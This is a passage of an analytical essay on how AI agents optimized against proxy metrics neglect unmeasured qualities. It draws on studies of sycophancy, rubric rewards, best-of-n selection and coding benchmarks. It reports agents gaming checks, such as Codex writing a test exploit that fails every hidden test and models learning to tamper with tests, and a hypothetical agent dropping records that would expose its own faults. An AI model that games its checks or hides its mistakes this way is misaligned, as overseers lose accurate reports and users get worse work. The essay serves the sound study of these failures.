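
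Scores measured on the starting policy's behaviors can also mislead about which behaviors training will increase. The Llama proxy scored the untrained Llama policy's invented answers about 0.56 standard deviations above honest uncertainty, yet training on that proxy made invented answers much rarer, probably because the policy learned to deflect the question, which it had seldom done before. A company that compares scores only for its agent's current behaviors can't tell how the metric would score one the agent hasn't learned yet.

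Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, connect prices to the direction of change. They show that the covariance between agreeing with the user and the learned reward, measured under the starting policy, determines whether sycophancy grows or shrinks. To see why, recall that developers often maximize proxy reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. The policy that does this best is

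$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{t\,r(y)}, \qquad t = \frac{1}{\beta}$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for output $y$. Let $q$ be the share of outputs with some trait. Differentiating that share with respect to $t$, at $t = 0$, gives the covariance between the trait and the reward. For a trait that an output either has or lacks, this is

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = q(1-q)\,(\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}})$$

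The term in brackets is the difference in score between outputs with the quality and outputs without it. Suppose that 80% of the support agent's records are usable, and that tickets with a usable record score 0.3 lower on closures because the record takes time. The share of usable records then starts to fall at a rate of $0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.3$, or about 5 percentage points per unit of $t$. If polite and curt replies score the same, politeness doesn't change at first, even though nobody measures politeness either.

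If we also assume that rewards vary by the same amount among tickets with and without a usable record, the formula gives the size of the decline. The odds of a usable record are multiplied by $e^{-0.3t}$, so the share of tickets with one falls to 75% at $t = 1$, 62% at $t = 3$ and 50% at about $t = 4.6$.

These numbers describe a policy that has fully adapted to its reward, and real training may stop far short of that. With the penalty of 0.005 that Wang, Du and colleagues used, $t$ is 200, so a reward difference of only 0.05 would multiply the odds by about 22,000. In some of their policies, the reward difference for sycophancy reached roughly 0.2, positive or negative, yet sycophancy barely changed. One reason may be that their training prompts rarely contained mistaken suggestions from users, although the prompts also rarely asked about nonexistent things, and invention did change. The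 formula is therefore more useful for predicting the direction of a change than its size.

Shapira and colleagues also found that differences in reward between agreeing and non-agreeing responses were common in their experiments and caused drift in every configuration. This is consistent with the other experiment, where sycophancy stayed stable and the difference in reward was small and didn't consistently favour agreement.

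### Where the unbacked reward came from

Besides invention and deflection, surface habits also raised proxy reward. Wang, Du and colleagues removed one habit at a time, such as formatting or closing summaries, from the finished answers and scored what remained. The drop in rent showed how much that habit had contributed.

For the Qwen policy trained on the Qwen proxy, formatting accounted for 35% of the rent gained in training. For policies trained on the Llama proxy, formatting accounted for at most 4%, and lists of external resources for about 5%. Longer answers were associated with 14% to 30%, depending on the combination, though some of this overlaps with formatting. Together, these surface habits and length explain at most half of the rent. The researchers found no answers that addressed the grader directly.

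The source of the rent shifted during training. At step 100, formatting in the same Qwen combination had a share of −20%, meaning that gold reward favoured it more than the proxy did. By step 600, it had the largest share of any identified habit. Best-of-n showed no rent from formatting because it can only choose among answers that the starting policy already writes. If the company uses best-of-n instead of training to save compute, it could therefore miss the habit that training will eventually amplify.

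Blocking one habit doesn't necessarily improve quality. A penalty on length shortened the answers, but it also reduced how often two outside judges preferred the trained policy to the starting one, from 67% of prompts to 60%. A reward equal to the lower of the two proxies' scores reduced the capture index from 0.41 to 0.22, but the judges preferred those answers only 61% of the time. The capture index is calculated from the gold reward, so a low value can be misleading if the gold reward is a poor measure of quality.

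### A medical checklist

The most severe loss in these experiments happened when the reward was based on a rubric, a human-readable list of criteria for a good answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes the usual form of this reward as a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. A language model judges which criteria an answer meets.

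*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this kind of training on medical questions. The researchers trained Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters for 300 steps, with three runs of each method and no KL penalty in the main experiment. They measured two qualities on a separate set of questions. Coverage was the score on detailed criteria for each question, the same kind of criteria that training had rewarded. Appropriateness was the score on criteria that practising physicians had written and that training never used, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

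For the smaller model, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model wrote about four times as much. When told only "My baby has a fever," it replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which required that the referral not be buried in the text. Two judges who saw the answers without a rubric also preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of the pairs on which they reached a stable decision.

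In a repeat of the experiment with more frequent measurements, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and to 23.8 by step 300, so 62% of the loss happened in the first sixth of training. The measurements showed no initial rise, so this curve looks more like that of a task with a negative $\alpha$ than like the usual rise followed by a fall.

The measured loss depended heavily on the judge. The main judge recorded a fall of 28 points and another recorded 19, from 33.7 to 14.4. A judge from the same model family as the one used in training recorded only 8, from 78.0 to 69.8. Training had optimized the policy for that kind of judge, which may explain the smaller drop. The main judge scored 0.62 on a standard measure of agreement with physicians' labels, close to the average physician's 0.65, but it did worse on criteria about complex responses. If the support company predicted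 neglect with one judge and measured it with another, the difference between judges could easily look like a deviation from the prediction.

### Changing only how the points add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to adding up separate points for each criterion. An answer can then miss the most important decision and make up the points with easy extras, such as advice to drink water. An earlier study it cites, by Mahmoud and colleagues, instead attributed the problem to criteria that leave out important failures.

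To separate the two explanations, the researchers kept the wording of every criterion and changed only how they turned the results into a reward. In one version, they sorted the criteria into two to five groups and gave points for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it.

Suppose a group has four criteria worth one point each. Under a plain sum, learning to meet one more criterion always earns a point. If the group earns its four points only when all the criteria are met, the average gain is four points multiplied by the probability that the answer meets the other three. If each of those is met half the time, independently, the gain is $4 \times 0.5^3$, or half a point. At 90% each, it is 2.9 points. If the answer always misses one of them, such as the key decision, adding the extra advice earns nothing.

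| Reward for the 4-billion-parameter model | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Plain sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Plain sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Plain sum, KL penalty of 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 |

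Grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness without reducing coverage, while shorter answers recovered almost none. A strong KL penalty recovered most of the loss but also removed most of the gain in coverage, and weaker penalties of 0.005 and 0.01 made almost no difference to appropriateness. The training material wasn't the cause either, since fine-tuning the model directly on example answers from the same rubric dataset raised appropriateness to 66.3.

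These controls show that the way a score combines its parts can change how much an unmeasured quality suffers, but summing explains only part of the loss. Every reward in the table that raised coverage by more than two points still left appropriateness at least 17 points below its starting level. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 to the rewritten groups narrowed that gap to 6 points, but coverage dropped from 35.0 to 30.5. The paper attributes the remaining loss to points still adding up between groups. That explanation looks incomplete, because a version with a single group, where nothing could add up, reached only 36.9 on appropriateness. An overall score for the whole list did no better.

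Measuring the neglected quality also helped only partly. When the researchers added one criterion requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person, appropriateness under the plain sum rose from 26.0 to 34.2. The judge applied this criterion badly. About half of the failures it recorded on the untrained model's answers were unwarranted, according to a check of a sample. So if the support company starts scoring fault records and they recover only partly, the cause could be an inaccurate score rather than a hidden goal.

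### Predicting losses from the reward

The researchers also examined the incentives before any training by editing the untrained model's answers and rescoring them. On medical questions, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, and a harmless paraphrase changed it by about 1 point. An answer could therefore score higher after losing its most important recommendation if it also named one more relevant item.

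They repeated part of this test for scientific questions, general dialogue and creative writing. The table's appropriateness score is the average of four general criteria, such as avoiding repetition and adapting to the user's situation, so its medical figure differs slightly from the earlier one.

| Subject | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding unrequested material | Change in appropriateness after training |
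|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 |

How much each rubric rewarded unrequested material correctly predicts that medicine would fare worst, but it doesn't predict the results for the other subjects. The writing rubric rewarded such material slightly more than the dialogue rubric did, yet appropriateness improved in writing. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* doesn't settle why, but suggests that writing models may work new material into a text instead of adding it at the end. It is hard to conclude more from only four subjects, whose rubrics also differ in length and style.

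In science, it is uncertain even whether training made the answers better or worse. One judge preferred the trained model's answers in nearly every decided pair, and another preferred the untrained model's in 90% of them. The trained answers were more complete but less focused, and the two judges weighed those qualities differently. The support company would face the same problem with long records that give the cause of a fault somewhere in the middle. It has to decide what makes a record usable before it can predict a decline.

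### Code that passes its tests

Most evidence from working agents comes from software development, where automated tests serve as the score. A code change can pass every test and still lack documentation, ignore the project's conventions or be hard to maintain.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI agents, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects (*Research Update*, 2025). The agent passed the tests, which it couldn't see, in 38% of runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. The researchers then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand, including four that had passed, and judged none ready to use.

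| Problem found in review | Of 11 that failed the tests | Of 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or inadequate | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Unscored problems were about as common in the passing submissions as in the failing ones. If effort on the tests had taken effort away from documentation within each task, the passing submissions should have had worse documentation. Four cases are too few to rule out such a tradeoff. The researchers estimated that the passing submissions needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, for tasks that had taken people 1.3 hours.

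METR (2026) followed this with a larger study using real maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes for problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted. The maintainers were not told which changes were AI-written, and they accepted only 68% of the human-written ones. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate received an adjusted score of 50%.

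Even good human work failed the maintainers' review almost a third of the time. After adjusting for this, scores from the automated tests were still 24 points higher than scores from the maintainers. Without the adjustment, the gap would have been 35 points. Maintainers rejected AI-written changes for poor style, for breaking other code and sometimes for not solving the problem at all.

It also mattered that reviewers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed developers and found that they were less willing to accept AI-written changes than human-written ones when both had passed automated checks. For changes that only reorganize code, 146 respondents rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher. These numbers overstate the effect of authorship, because the question about the AI version came second and was worded differently.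 But if reviewers know who wrote each change, any gap they record between AI and human work might still partly reflect distrust of AI.

A maintainer's decision is an imperfect gold reward in other ways. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects accepted 73.5% of the AI-written changes it examined, including many that introduced new warnings from code-checking tools. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that agents claimed would make software faster. Only one in nine included a speed test, and the study found no link between including one and being accepted. Training an agent on acceptance would therefore do little to encourage such tests. Automated tests can instead be too strict. OpenAI notes that tests written for one solution may reject other valid ones.

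METR's studies show which qualities are missing from code that passes its tests, but they don't show that optimizing for tests caused the loss. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have written poor documentation even before it was trained on coding tasks. METR does not claim that agents can't pass review, since the agents had only one attempt and no feedback. It suspects that better instructions would fix many of the problems.

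The 2026 study included five models, released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and their maintainer scores improved by 9.6 points a year less than their test scores. Each model shows the gap between the two scores at a single point, and we don't know how strongly developers optimized it for tests. The models also differ in many other ways, so their gaps can't be read as a curve. The trend is also weak. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

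## How much optimization pressure a deployed agent has been under

The amount of optimization pressure on the support company's agent may be unknown, as it is for the models in METR's study. The company can count closed tickets and have engineers grade fault records, but a baseline also needs a value for that pressure, which is the horizontal axis of the curve. The overoptimization experiments measured it as KL divergence from the starting policy, which works well for comparing runs of one optimization method but badly for comparing different methods.

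### Where KL divergence fails

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence from the starting policy than best-of-n does, both to improve gold reward and to damage it. Best-of-n stays near the starting policy because its KL grows only with the logarithm of $n$. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the previous one, and without a KL penalty the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, some training runs went beyond 200 nats, which best-of-n would need about $10^{87}$ answers to reach.

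Much of the extra KL can come from changes unrelated to the score. Suppose the support agent used to make ten independent choices of style at random, such as whether to greet customers by first name, and training fixes each of them at 99.9% one way. These habits don't affect closures or fault records, but each adds 0.69 nats, so together they add almost 7, as much as best-of-2,600 sampling.

An important change in behavior can also produce only a tiny KL. Suppose one ticket in 100 involves a fault the agent caused, and the agent stops writing usable records for those tickets only. The divergence on such a ticket is $\ln(1/0.2)$, or 1.6 nats, but the average over all tickets is 0.016 nats. The overall share of usable records falls by less than one percentage point, but the lost records are the ones that would expose the agent's mistakes.

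KL divergence also depends on the length of the task, because the divergence of a whole transcript is the sum of the average divergences at each step. At an average of 0.02 nats per step, the total is 1 nat over 50 steps and 10 nats over 500. A KL value measured on single answers therefore can't be applied to a long task.

### Using the score instead

Gao and colleagues suggest the proxy score as an alternative measure of optimization pressure. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike than they did on the KL scale. Harmless habits of style don't add to this measure, because they don't raise the score. The support company can also measure the proxy score without access to the model's probabilities.

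The two methods still didn't match exactly. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to achieve the same gold reward, but it later reached a higher peak. Without a good formula for the proxy score, it is also hard to predict how far a planned training run will move the agent along this axis.

A deployed agent's score can also rise for reasons other than optimization pressure. A more capable model may close more tickets without any training on closures, and a month of easy tickets raises the count for every agent. Once an agent closes nearly every ticket, more training could keep changing its behaviour while the closure rate hardly moves. The score is therefore most useful for comparing versions of one agent on the same tickets, when their closure rates are well below 100%.

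### Three sources of pressure

Training is one of several ways a metric can shape an agent. The software that runs the agent may attempt a task several times and keep the attempt that scores highest. The organization deploying it may also keep whichever models, prompts and workflows score well. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, similarly distinguishes between changing a model's weights, selecting among its outputs and revising its prompts.

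| Source of pressure | What an outside deployer can observe | What only the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The finished model's behaviour and any published account of its training | The starting policy, the rewards, the KL and the checkpoints it rejected |
| Search and retries at run time | The attempts its own software makes and the rule for choosing among them | Any sampling and ranking that happens behind the model's interface |
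| Selection by the organization | Every version it tried and how each scored, if it kept records | The versions that the developer tried and dropped before release |

A company that rents its agent can't simply use the developer's previous release as the starting policy, because that release may also differ in its data and underlying model.

Optimization pressure from retries is easier to measure. Suppose that the agent closes a ticket in 30% of attempts and the software retries until one succeeds. The final attempt then follows the distribution of successful attempts, whose KL divergence from the original distribution is $\ln(1/0.3)$, or 1.2 nats, about the same as for best-of-eight sampling. If careful records make an attempt less likely to succeed, retrying selects against them, even though developers may think of it as a reliability feature.

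As Wahi points out, a deployer can read every line it changed in a prompt and still not know what the change will do, because one new line can alter behaviour greatly and a long addition may have almost no effect.

### Choosing a prompt is best-of-n

Suppose the support company writes 64 versions of its agent's prompt, tries each on 100 tickets and keeps the one that closes the most. This is best-of-n with prompts in place of answers, and the usual shortcut gives

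$$\ln 64 - \frac{63}{64} = 4.16 - 0.98 \approx 3.2 \text{ nats}$$

Adding these 3.2 nats to the KL from training would be wrong, because they measure a change in which prompt the company uses, not in the agent's behaviour. If all 64 prompts have the same effect, the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. If the winning prompt tells the agent to skip the records and the usable share drops from 80% to 1%, its behaviour has changed by 1.5 nats per ticket, or about 150 nats over 100 tickets.

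KL divergences from successive steps don't add up, even when they describe the same behaviour. Suppose training lowers the usable share from 80% to 65%, and a new prompt lowers it to 50%. The divergences of the two steps are 0.061 and 0.047 nats, which sum to 0.108, but the divergence from start to finish is 0.223. Their square roots almost add up here (0.25 and 0.22, against 0.47 for the whole change), and Gao and colleagues assume that square roots add in their formula for repeated rounds of training. But this works only if both steps push behaviour in the same direction.

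The score gained by choosing a prompt is also easy to overestimate. Suppose the 64 prompts have true closure rates around 60%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Testing each prompt on 100 tickets adds random error with a standard deviation of 4.9 points. The prompt with the highest score will appear about 12 points better than average, but its true advantage will be less than 2 points. The company therefore has to measure the gain on new tickets to learn how far selection has moved the agent.

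*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) found that a model judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the small set used to tune its prompt, but only about half the time on the full set. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) tested its optimized prompt on topics not used in the optimization. Putting the answer first usually helped, but the agent sometimes committed to a wrong answer where it had hedged under the original prompt.

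Selection can favour neglect even if nobody intends it. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) examined an automatically written prompt that scored unusually well on a logic task. One of its instructions was never to answer "unknown", the least common correct answer. *PrefPO* (2026) also found optimized prompts that gamed their criteria and made responses worse in ways the target metric missed. In a production system described by Wahi, a new prompt raised the pass rate for the agent's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

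### Pressure from selecting among attempts

An experimenter using best-of-$n$ at run time can control optimization pressure directly by choosing $n$. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) examines how gold reward changes as $n$ increases. The paper ranks all possible answers by proxy score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The rank $u$ of the answer that best-of-$n$ picks then has probability density $nu^{n-1}$, which concentrates near 1 as $n$ grows. The curve of gold reward against $n$ therefore depends on how gold reward varies with rank, especially near the top.

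In their toy example, quality is highest at the 92nd percentile of the proxy score and falls to zero at the top. Their formula gives an average gold reward of 0.19 for one answer, 0.68 for 12 answers and 0.32 for 80.

Khalaf and colleagues show that gold reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. It can also turn more than once, contrary to a theorem they state that it turns at most once. Suppose quality equals rank up to 0.999, then drops to zero and climbs back to 1 over the last thousandth. The average rises to 0.96 at about $n = 45$, falls to 0.70 at about 1,800 and recovers to 0.99 at 100,000. The theorem's proof applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with $n$. A forecaster who has found one peak can't assume that gold reward will keep falling after it.

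For the main experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters and proxies with 44 million, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons with either clean labels or 25% noise. They scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts and found cases in which gold reward rose and then fell as $n$, the number of answers to choose from, increased. They could avoid the fall by choosing a smaller $n$ or by using soft best-of-n, which picks at random but favours high scores. In a separate synthetic test, they reversed the proxy's ranking for only the top 5% of answers. From about $n = 50$, a well-tuned soft selection produced about 10% more gold reward than always taking the top answer. Describing the optimization pressure therefore requires the selection rule as well as the number of attempts.

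*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended this to agents that act over many steps. A robot policy proposed up to 75 candidate actions at a time, and a simulator scored each for safety and progress. The researchers added known errors to the simulator but left the policy and the robot's environment unchanged. They ran 60 tasks ten times for each kind of error and each number of candidates.

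| Result over all 60 tasks | 1 candidate | 75, faulty simulator | 75, accurate simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe completion | 43.8% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| Episodes with a safety violation | 10.3% | 9.1% | 4.5% |

On average, selection with a faulty simulator still helped, though much less than with an accurate one. Results on some tasks got worse. In one group of human-safety tasks, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. These figures don't show how common such reversals are, because the researchers chose these tasks for showing the effect and each percentage comes from only 50 episodes.

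A more controlled test reused the same situations and candidate actions. The researchers chose the action with the best progress score among those the simulator predicted to be safe. This method selected an unsafe action in 95 decisions when choosing from the first 5 candidates and in 161 when choosing from all 75. Nothing else differed, so the extra unsafe choices must come from selecting among more candidates.

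An episode could include up to 40 such selections. Best-of-75 allows at most 3.3 nats per selection, or about 133 nats over a whole episode. An agent can therefore come under heavy optimization pressure at run time even if it chooses among only a moderate number of candidates each time.

### Pressure from repeated feedback

An agent can also revise its work in response to a judge's comments. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 revise 23 college application essays over five rounds. The same model served as author and judge, and in each role it saw either one or three earlier rounds, giving four combinations and 92 sequences of essays per model. Three people graded each version on the same ten-point scale as the judge, and no grader saw two versions from the same sequence.

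With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose and then levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. A fresh copy of the judge that saw only one essay at a time stayed close to the human scores, so using a model as the judge doesn't by itself explain the gap. The gap was clear when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and larger when both saw three instead of one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant. The amount of pressure from five rounds of feedback therefore depends on what the author and judge share.

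The effect also differed between qualities. For GPT-3.5, human and model scores both kept rising for grammar and punctuation, but human scores for depth, detail and style stopped improving after one round or fell in the last few. With GPT-4, the gap between human and model scores was smaller and human scores rose in the later rounds, which suggests that stronger models may be less affected.

Both models are now several generations old, but recent judges have a related weakness. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that judges without a reference answer reward plausible answers rather than correct ones, and that using stronger judges or ensembles did not remove the problem. Making the judge commit to its own answer first cut the rate at which it accepted wrong answers from 71.9% to 1.2%. Two companies could therefore run the same agent for the same number of rounds and get very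 different results because their judges' instructions differ in a detail like this.

### Which comparisons are sound

A deployer can learn most by running the same agent at several known levels of added pressure. Because the agent's training is the same at every level, it can't explain a change in the results. The support company could have its agent attempt each of 200 tickets 16 times in a test environment, score the attempts the same way it scores closures, and ask engineers to grade the records.

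A single batch is enough to estimate the result for every $n$ up to 16, using the method that Gao and colleagues used for their curves. Sort the $N$ attempts at a ticket from lowest to highest score. If someone picks $n$ of them at random and keeps the best, the attempt in position $i$ wins with probability

$$\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

With four attempts and $n = 2$, the probabilities are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Averaging the engineers' grades with these probabilities as weights gives the expected record quality for best-of-two and requires no access to the model's own probabilities.

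Comparisons between different agents are much weaker. The models in CheatBench, for instance, come from different developers, who may have trained them under very different pressure. Even published KL values wouldn't be enough to compare them, because the rule of Aouad and colleagues implies that two agents with the same KL can differ in quality if their reward models learned from different amounts of data.

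The company's own curve starts from the agent as it is now, so it can show how much worse the records would get with more selection, but not how much of the existing 30-point fall came from training. To measure that, engineers have to grade versions of the agent saved during training, and if the company rents its agent, only the developer can provide those versions.

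## Whether working agents follow smooth curves

The support company can plot record quality against added selection pressure by having its agent attempt the same tickets many times. Extending that curve beyond the measured levels assumes that the agent will keep doing more of what it already does. That assumption is reasonable if the agent gradually puts less effort into its records. But if it finds a new way of closing tickets, record quality may drop suddenly. Experiments with agents show both patterns, and averaging many runs can make sudden changes look gradual.

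### Gradual growth across many runs

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far test results overstate the quality of software that agents write. Its 30 programming tasks range from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. Agents can run visible tests, each of which checks one feature. Hidden tests combine the same features, as a real user would. The "reward hacking gap" is the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

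Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap was larger for larger programs. Its 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. This is weak evidence of a smooth law because the fit was loose ($R^2 = 0.21$) and program length is not a measure of optimization pressure, since longer programs are also harder to write.

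Zhao and colleagues also looked at pressure more directly by tracking the gap as agents spent more steps revising their code, and found mixed results. For OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, the typical gap grew late in the search, but it stayed flatter under a method that always kept the best version so far. Codex got its best hidden-test results with a method that explores several branches at once, but OpenCode, an open-source agent, had its largest gap with that method.

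*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier study by the same group that the *SpecBench* paper reprints as an appendix, shows a clearer rise. Agents tried to speed up 43 small programs that run on graphics processors. The proxy was each program's speed on its own, and the true measure was how fast a whole model trained with the program inserted. The share of tasks with a proxy gain but no real gain rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

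The exact values are uncertain. Elsewhere, the study gives an overall rate of 73.8% for the same benchmark, from runs of 100 steps, and doesn't explain why this is higher than the end of the curve. The rate also varied with how often agents were asked to check their own work for gaming. It was 78.5% without checks, 81.6% when 10% of steps were followed by a check, 61.5% at 15% and 79.9% at 20%. There is no obvious reason why only the middle frequency should help, so much of the difference may be noise.

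### Gaps without gaming

Honest mistakes can also produce a gap between visible and hidden results. In a scripted example from *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026), an agent has to process six orders. It honestly records all six and marks them complete but makes mistakes in three, so its proxy score is 100% and its true progress is 50%. An agent that games the score can produce the same gap. The paper therefore counts an exploit as successful only if undoing it would lower the proxy score.

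By that standard, little of what *SpecBench* measured was deliberate gaming. Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found few deliberate exploits. More often, an agent had built each feature separately and the features didn't work together. The agent may have neglected to connect them because the visible tests didn't reward it, or connecting them may have been too difficult. Adding visible tests of combined features cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on one database task, but widened it by 25 points on a compiler task.

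*SpecBench* also tested a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor, which Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. Its developers had checked it against more than 900 valid programs. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. It lost almost all the missing points on faulty programs that a compiler should reject, which the developers' tests had never covered. This gap resembles the support agent's fault records more closely than any exploit does. However, without measurements from earlier versions, we can't tell whether optimization made the compiler worse at rejecting faulty programs or it never had that ability.

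Wahi suggests reporting how much the gap has changed since the start of optimization, as well as its current size. This distinguishes a score that was always too generous from one that optimization has made less accurate. It doesn't show whether gaming caused the change, because a more ambitious program can also contain more honest mistakes.

### Jumps inside a smooth average

*SpecBench* reports a run in which an agent changed abruptly from solving the task to exploiting the tests. Codex wrote a genuine version of a compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it wrote an exploit that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search selected the exploit because its visible score was higher. The proxy (the visible score) rose 44 points and true quality (the hidden score) fell 43, with no gradual decline between the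 two versions.

An average over many such runs can still look smooth if they jump at different times. Suppose that each run has the same chance of finding a proxy-only gain at every step, and keeps it once found. After $n$ steps, the share of runs with one is

$$1 - (1-h)^n$$

where $h$ is the chance per step. This is a smooth curve, although every run on it changes all at once.

The formula also shows the risk of extrapolating from early results. If $h$ is about 3%, which matches the 26.4% that the earlier study found after 10 steps, the predicted share after 100 steps is 95%, but the researchers observed 57.8%. Either the tasks differ in how easily an agent finds such a gain, or some runs later replace it with a real one. The support company would have the same problem if some kinds of ticket offered an easy shortcut and others offered none.

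A smooth average may be enough for a forecast about thousands of tickets, but the company usually deploys one agent, trained once. If an agent can either learn a shortcut in training or miss it, an average over many training runs may not describe any of them. Suppose half of all runs leave 75% of records usable and the other half leave 15%. The average is 45%, and an agent from either half would differ from it by 30 points.

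### When training finds a shortcut

Researchers saw sudden changes in reinforcement learning before language-model agents became common. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied nine combinations of an environment and a flawed reward. They made agents more capable, mainly by using larger models, but also by training them for longer or giving them more actions and observations. More capable agents tended to earn a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. Four combinations showed a phase transition, a threshold at which the proxy reward rose rapidly and the true reward fell rapidly. They concluded that extrapolating visible trends would not catch every case of reward hacking.

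An old curve may not hold when a company upgrades its agent to a larger model, because a threshold could lie beyond the two policy sizes that Gao and colleagues compared.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) examined when hacking appears during language model training. The models had to solve arithmetic puzzles in a small coding environment where they could also tamper with the test. The proxy reward was whether the test passed, and the true reward was whether the answer was correct. Training used the proxy reward and a small reward for correct formatting, but not the true reward.

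Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack. The rest got better at the puzzles. The researchers then took the models that hadn't learned to hack, fine-tuned them on about 15,600 examples from OpenAI's o4-mini, and trained them with reinforcement learning again. They had kept only examples that passed the test, but about 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. Hacking rates were still near zero after fine-tuning, but most of the models began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and two reached peak rates of 80% to 90%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 stayed near zero throughout.

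So a model that almost never hacks before reinforcement learning could either stay honest or end up hacking almost constantly. The published curves don't show exactly how abrupt the change was, because the researchers smoothed them with a rolling average.

In a further test on three smaller models, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating. Hacking began later with 5% than with the larger shares. In one model, the hacking rate eventually reached about 80% with all three shares, but in the other two it levelled off at a lower rate with 5% than with 10% or 20%.

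A rare behaviour can seem to appear suddenly when its odds grow by a constant factor. Suppose an agent initially closes one support ticket in 1,000 with a shortcut that leaves no usable record, and each round of training multiplies the odds of using the shortcut by $e$, or about 2.7. Among the other tickets, the share with usable records starts at 80% and falls by 2 points per round. The company measures the share of tickets with usable records before training and after each of the first three rounds, then fits a straight line to the four measurements.

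| Round | Tickets closed by the shortcut | Usable records | Prediction from the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 5% | 68% | 70% |
| 6 | 29% | 48% | 65% |
| 8 | 75% | 16% | 61% |

The line fits well at first because the shortcut is still too rare to affect the average. By round 8, its prediction is almost 45 points too high. The metric caused the entire fall in this example, but if the company used this line as its incentive-only baseline, it would find a very large deviation and might suspect a hidden goal.

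The rule may also explain why the share of cheating examples affects when hacking begins. If the shortcut starts with ten times the odds, its growth curve shifts about 2.3 rounds earlier and keeps the same shape. This roughly matches the model whose hacking rates converged. It doesn't explain the two models whose final rates differed, so other factors must also limit the growth.

Checking tickets for the shortcut itself would give an earlier warning than tracking average record quality. In round 3, the agent uses the shortcut to close about 2% of tickets, so a sample of 200 would very likely contain at least one example. But someone would have to recognize it, and a sample can't reveal a shortcut that the agent has never tried.

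### When the shortcut comes first

In some environments, there may be no gradual phase to measure. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on simple grid games that give the agent a reward and separately track a hidden score for what the designer wants. Before training, the models did badly on both measures, without the gap between them that appeared later. During training, the models found a rewarding but unintended strategy almost immediately and kept repeating it.

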